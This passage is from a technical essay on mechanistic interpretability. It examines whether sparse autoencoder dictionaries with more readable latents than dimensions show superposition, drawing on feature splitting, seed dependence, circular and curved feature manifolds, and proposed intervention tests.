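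Neither control had a learned encoder, so both are easier to beat than the frozen or soft-frozen decoder. The matching task would be a good test of those baselines, since it already separates trained latents from random ones by a wide margin. No published study appears to have tried this, or to have tested a new autoencoder design against all three.

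## Do more readable latents than dimensions show superposition?

Readable latents support superposition only by their number. The argument is that a layer with more readable latents than dimensions must represent more features than dimensions. In the one-layer transformer that Bricken and colleagues studied, readable latents fairly clearly outnumber neurons. Their main dictionary had 3,636 latents that fired more than very rarely, for 512 neurons, so it would be enough for one in seven to be readable, and the human ratings suggest that more than half were. It is much less clear that each readable latent corresponds to a separate feature of the model.

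### The case for the inference

Part of the case for superposition is that latent activations can be recovered at all, which Bricken and colleagues call "kind of miraculous." A long list of latent activations can be recovered from a much shorter activation vector only if the list is mostly zeros, and even then an exact search is intractable in general. If a simple encoder given no information about meaning finds sparse lists whose entries match recognizable topics, a natural explanation is that the activations are sums of many sparse features. Such features can be very rare. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which their Arabic latent fires.

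Similar latents also appeared in a second transformer that Bricken and colleagues studied. The closest match to the Arabic latent had an activation correlation of 0.91, above the median of 0.72.

The strongest evidence comes from the model's outputs, which the autoencoder was not trained on. When Bricken and colleagues removed the Arabic latent's contribution, the model got worse at predicting tokens in Arabic script.

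However, the effects of matching latents are less similar than their activations. For the two Arabic latents, the correlation between their effects on all possible next tokens was only 0.23. Another pair, which fires on abbreviations of the journal name PLOS One, had an activation correlation of 0.98 but a negative correlation between effects. Both latents strongly promote the period that comes next, and their effects on all other tokens look like noise. Bricken and colleagues call this noise interference and say superposition predicts it. But the MLP layer writes into a residual stream of only 128 dimensions, where tens of thousands of tokens can't all have orthogonal directions. Any direction would therefore affect many irrelevant tokens, even if the MLP layer had no more features than neurons.

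### Rotated features and combined features

Lawrence Chan's forum post is useful for testing the inference. Chan (2024), in *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity*, distinguishes the observation that neurons respond to unrelated things from superposition, which is one explanation of it. Chan gives three ways in which neurons can be polysemantic without superposition:

- the features are orthogonal but not aligned with the neurons
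- the model represents features nonlinearly
- the representation is compositional and has no separate features

In the comments, Chan says that the post was a response to two conversations in which people had assumed that superposition was just polysemanticity.

The post is about neurons, but each of these cases is also relevant to latents. Counting more readable latents than dimensions is meant to rule out the first case. Readability alone can't rule it out, because Cunningham and colleagues' dictionaries with fewer latents than dimensions scored as well as larger ones. Bricken and colleagues' smallest dictionary, with one latent per neuron, was also readable enough for them to trace how its latents interact. When the model writes a variable name such as ARRAY_MAX_VALUE, one latent fires on the capitalized words and another on the underscores, and each promotes the tokens that activate the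 other.

The number of readable latents is evidence of superposition only if a dictionary has one latent per feature, and sparsity can favor more. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, give the example of a network that represents three colors and three shapes. A small dictionary might learn six latents, one for each color and shape. A larger one might learn nine, one for each combination, such as "blue square", because then only one latent is active per input instead of two. If the color and the shape each have strength 1 and their directions are at right angles, the L1 penalty falls from 2 to $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$.

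Suppose the six features have orthogonal directions in a six-dimensional layer, so there is no superposition. The larger dictionary still has nine latents, all easy to describe. A researcher who counted them would wrongly conclude that the layer represents more features than it has dimensions.

### Splitting in larger dictionaries

Something like this happens as real dictionaries grow, and Bricken and colleagues call it feature splitting. Their smallest dictionary had a single base64 latent. Their main dictionary had three in its place, one responding mainly to letters, one mainly to digits and one to strings that encode ordinary text. A dictionary with 16,384 latents had many more for base64.

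Some splits reflect differences that affect the model's predictions. A digit in base64 is rarely followed by another digit, because the tokenizer would have merged the two into one token, so the digit latent promotes digits much less than the letter latent does. The pattern is more complicated than a tree, since latents from a smaller dictionary can both split and merge in a larger one.

Bricken and colleagues conjecture that there is an ideal set of true features and that small dictionaries return a coarser summary of it. But they also write that on some versions of the theory, finding the correct number of features "may not be well-posed". For example, they found a hundred or more latents for "the" in different contexts, which could have two explanations. The model might represent "the" and "physics" separately, and the sparsity penalty might have caused the autoencoder to combine them.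 Or the model might have a separate feature for "the" in physics, because it can then promote the specific nouns that follow, instead of adding a list of words that follow "the" to a list of physics words. Bricken and colleagues think the second explanation is true to some extent.

Leask and colleagues studied splitting in GPT-2 Small, using eight dictionaries with 768 to 98,304 latents for a 768-dimensional residual stream. They asked whether any dictionary size yields "canonical units", a unique and complete list of features that can't be divided further. Their first method, stitching, adds latents from a larger dictionary to a smaller one and measures reconstruction. Latents whose decoder direction had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every latent in the smaller dictionary usually improved reconstruction. More similar latents usually made it worse, because the stitched dictionary then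 represented the same information twice. Going from 768 to 1,536 latents added 657 with no close counterpart in the smaller dictionary, including one for the phrase "make sure". This helps the argument from counting, because splitting alone would not have added missing information.

Their second method suggests the opposite. They trained another autoencoder on the 49,152 decoder directions of a large dictionary. It had 2,304 "meta-latents", and about four were active for each direction. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words that start with a capital E. To check these decompositions, they gave GPT-4o mini descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and asked it to pick the latent from five options. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

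Many of the 49,152 latents therefore seem to be combinations of simpler parts. The 2,304 meta-latents still outnumber the model's 768 dimensions three to one, but they explained only 55% of the variance in the latents' directions, and Leask and colleagues chose their number too. Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size is correct and that researchers should choose a size to suit the task. If so, dictionary size can't measure how many features the model has.

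### Different seeds, different latents

The latents also depend on the autoencoder's random initialization. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two autoencoders with 32,768 latents on an MLP layer of Pythia-160M, using the same data in the same order but different random initializations. They paired the latents one to one to maximize average cosine similarity, once using encoder directions and once using decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if both pairings matched it to the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

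The two dictionaries shared only 42% of their latents. For Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 latents, 30% were shared. Among nine autoencoders trained on the Pythia layer, about 35% of the latents in a typical one had no counterpart in the other eight. Latents found by more of the autoencoders were easier to interpret on average, but some unshared ones also scored well. One for abbreviations in citations of US Supreme Court cases had a detection score of 0.87, although its similarity to its partner in the other dictionary was only 0.10.

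Together, the nine dictionaries contain about 103,000 latents that appear in only one of them (35% of 32,768, times nine), for a layer with a 768-dimensional output. This count would keep growing with further training runs.

This might be because Pythia has far more features than any one dictionary can hold, so each run finds a different subset. That would strongly support superposition. Or there might be many equally good ways to divide up the same activations, in which case we would learn little about the model from the total. Paulo and Belrose prefer the second explanation and describe a dictionary as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of activation space.

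Overlap falls as dictionaries get larger, which seems to count against a fixed list of features, because larger samples from such a list should overlap more. However, larger dictionaries also reach rarer features, for which there is less training data and chance matters more. Most of the latents that fired most often were shared, while most of the rarest were not. Longer training increased the overlap, which suggests that some of the disagreement between dictionaries comes from incomplete training. Overlap also depends on architecture. Earlier studies of smaller ReLU dictionaries for GPT-2 found that different seeds shared more than 90% of latents, while Paulo and Belrose found that TopK dictionaries shared fewer than ReLU ones even at the same sparsity. These results don't settle which reading is right, but they do mean that a single dictionary's latents are not a list of the model's features.

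### One angle, eight latents

Chan's second case, nonlinear representation, is the hardest for the argument from counting. Suppose a model represents one continuous variable, the time of day, as an angle $\theta$, and that a two-dimensional part of its activations is $x = (\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$. Midnight is at 0 degrees and 6 a.m. is at 90 degrees.

Now give a dictionary eight latents whose directions $d_1, \dots, d_8$ are 45 degrees apart, and let

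$$z_i = \begin{cases} x \cdot d_i & \text{if } x \cdot d_i > \cos 22.5^\circ \approx 0.92 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Each latent fires on one 45-degree arc, which is three hours, and exactly one fires at a time. Their descriptions would be like "around noon" and "mid-afternoon". A judge could use them to predict activations almost perfectly, so all eight would count as readable. The dictionary has four times as many latents as dimensions.

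It also reconstructs well. If $x$ is at an angle $\delta$ from the active latent's direction, the squared error is $\sin^2\delta$. When all times are equally common, $m$ latents explain

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{m}{4\pi}\sin\frac{2\pi}{m}$$

of the variance, which gives the following results:

| Latents | Latents per dimension | Hours covered by each | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 6 | 82% |
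| 8 | 4 | 3 | 95% |
| 24 | 12 | 1 | 99.4% |

Adding latents always helps, and each one remains easy to describe, so a researcher would find no reason in the scores, the reconstruction or the sparsity to stop at any particular number. Other common checks, such as comparing two dictionaries, would also miss the problem. A second dictionary could have its arcs in different places, but each of its directions would be within 22.5 degrees of one in the first, a cosine similarity of at least 0.92. The two dictionaries would therefore share all eight latents by Paulo and Belrose's criterion.

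Trained autoencoders behave like this. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained ReLU autoencoders with 4, 8 and 24 latents on points from a circle, and each latent learned to fire on its own arc. Adding latents kept lowering the loss slowly until there were dozens. They also simulated how a dictionary divides its latents between one common feature of this kind and many ordinary ones. With unfavorable settings, a dictionary of 100 million latents found only 3 million features, because most latents went to the common one.

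They don't know whether autoencoders for language models are in this situation. In their experiments, when the points also varied in distance from the center, extra latents soon stopped helping and the arcs did not appear.

### Circles and curves in language models

Some real representations look like the toy circle. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, grouped the latents of existing dictionaries by the similarity of their decoder directions and looked at the activations each group reconstructs. In GPT-2, they found groups in which the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century lie in order around a circle. They also found circles for days and months in Mistral 7B.

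They also tested whether models use the circles. Given the prompt "Two days from Monday is", they moved the representation of Monday to another day's position on the circle and set the rest of the activation to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation did. The models only partly master these tasks, though, and Mistral solved 31 of the 49 weekday problems.

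Engels and colleagues keep the superposition hypothesis but restate it to say that a layer represents many more low-dimensional features than it has dimensions, where some features are lines and others are circles or more complicated shapes. To test this version, researchers have to group latents into families and count the families. The count then depends on how similar two latents must be to belong together, which is again the researcher's choice.

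The closest real parallel to the eight latents is in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how the model decides when to start a new line in fixed-width text, which requires tracking how many characters are already on the current line. They found ten latents for this count, each firing over its own range, such as 35 to 55 characters, with about two active at a time. The average activations for counts from 1 to 150 lie along a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of their variance. When the researchers replaced only the six-dimensional part with the average for a different count, the model broke the line in a different place.

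Here, ten readable latents in six dimensions represent one variable in the model. Gurnee and colleagues found similar latents in dictionaries of different sizes, so recurrence across dictionaries doesn't show that the latents belong together either. They describe the latents and the curve as two valid views of the same thing, but call splitting it into many latents a "complexity tax" on interpretation. *Chasing the counting manifold in open LLMs*, a replication by the company T-Tech, found similar latents and reports that automatic descriptions often miss their role in counting.

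The weekday circle is a less clear case. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" moves the representation towards Sunday, which suggested a continuous variable. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) dispute this in *Spokes, not a Ring*. In Llama 3.1 8B, they moved an early-layer activation around the circle at constant speed, and the model's later activations and predictions changed little near each weekday and quickly in between. Clock times shifted the representation by at most 6.3 degrees, similar to the shifts from irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy", while neighboring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Moving along the circle had almost no effect on the hour that the model predicted for, say, a train's departure, whereas moving off the circle changed it by one to two hours.

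If Gupta and colleagues are right, seven latents, one per weekday, would be an accurate description. The weekdays would also satisfy Shi and colleagues' definition of superposition, because seven overlapping directions share a plane and a decoder can recover all of them. An autoencoder would treat the eight times of day in the toy example in much the same way, but those latents would divide one variable at arbitrary points. Telling the two cases apart requires looking at what the model does between the latents' directions.

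### Three claims about sparse structure

Whether the count supports superposition depends on which of three claims one has in mind. Text may have sparse structure, the activations may carry it, and the model may compute with it. Each claim needs its own test:

| Claim | Test | Result that would support it | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text has sparse structure | Train dictionaries on several transformers with random weights | Readable latents appear and recur across the networks | Readable latents appear only in trained networks |
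| The activations carry it | Fix a list of more facts than dimensions in advance and read them all back from the activations | Accurate readouts of more facts than dimensions, much better than from a random network | Accuracy collapses once the list exceeds the number of dimensions |
| The model computes with it | Change one variable at a time, with random changes of the same size as a control | The output changes as the description predicts and other behavior stays the same | The output changes no more than under the random control |

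Dictionaries for random transformers contain readable latents for single tokens, which already supports the first claim. This finding also weakens the evidence from recurrence. Bricken and colleagues trained their two transformers on the same text, so latents that reflect only the text should recur in both. Matching the latents of two random transformers would show how much of the median correlation of 0.72 comes from the text alone.

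The most direct evidence for the second claim comes from Karvonen and colleagues' chess model and doesn't use latents. Linear classifiers recovered the board almost perfectly, and the 768 facts about it outnumber the model's 512 dimensions. Pawns never stand on the first or last rank, which removes 32 facts, but the remaining 736 still exceed 512. This looks like superposition by Shi and colleagues' definition. But the problem of the circle remains. A king stands on exactly one square, so the 64 facts about the white king could be 64 points on one curved surface, with the king's position as a single variable.

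The claim that a network represents more features than it has dimensions can hold even if the network has learned nothing, since a random transformer's activations carry the identities of far more tokens than it has dimensions. If "represents" means only that a decoder can read the features back, superposition is almost guaranteed and not very informative.

The third claim is the one that matters for understanding a model, and testing it requires intervention. The experiments on weekdays and character counts are good examples because they changed one variable and checked a specific prediction. Gupta and colleagues' method can also distinguish several discrete features from one continuous variable, by moving the activation from one latent's direction to the next and checking whether the output changes gradually or in steps. Each of these experiments covers only one variable. To show superposition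 in this sense, researchers would have to pass the same test with more separate variables than the layer has dimensions.
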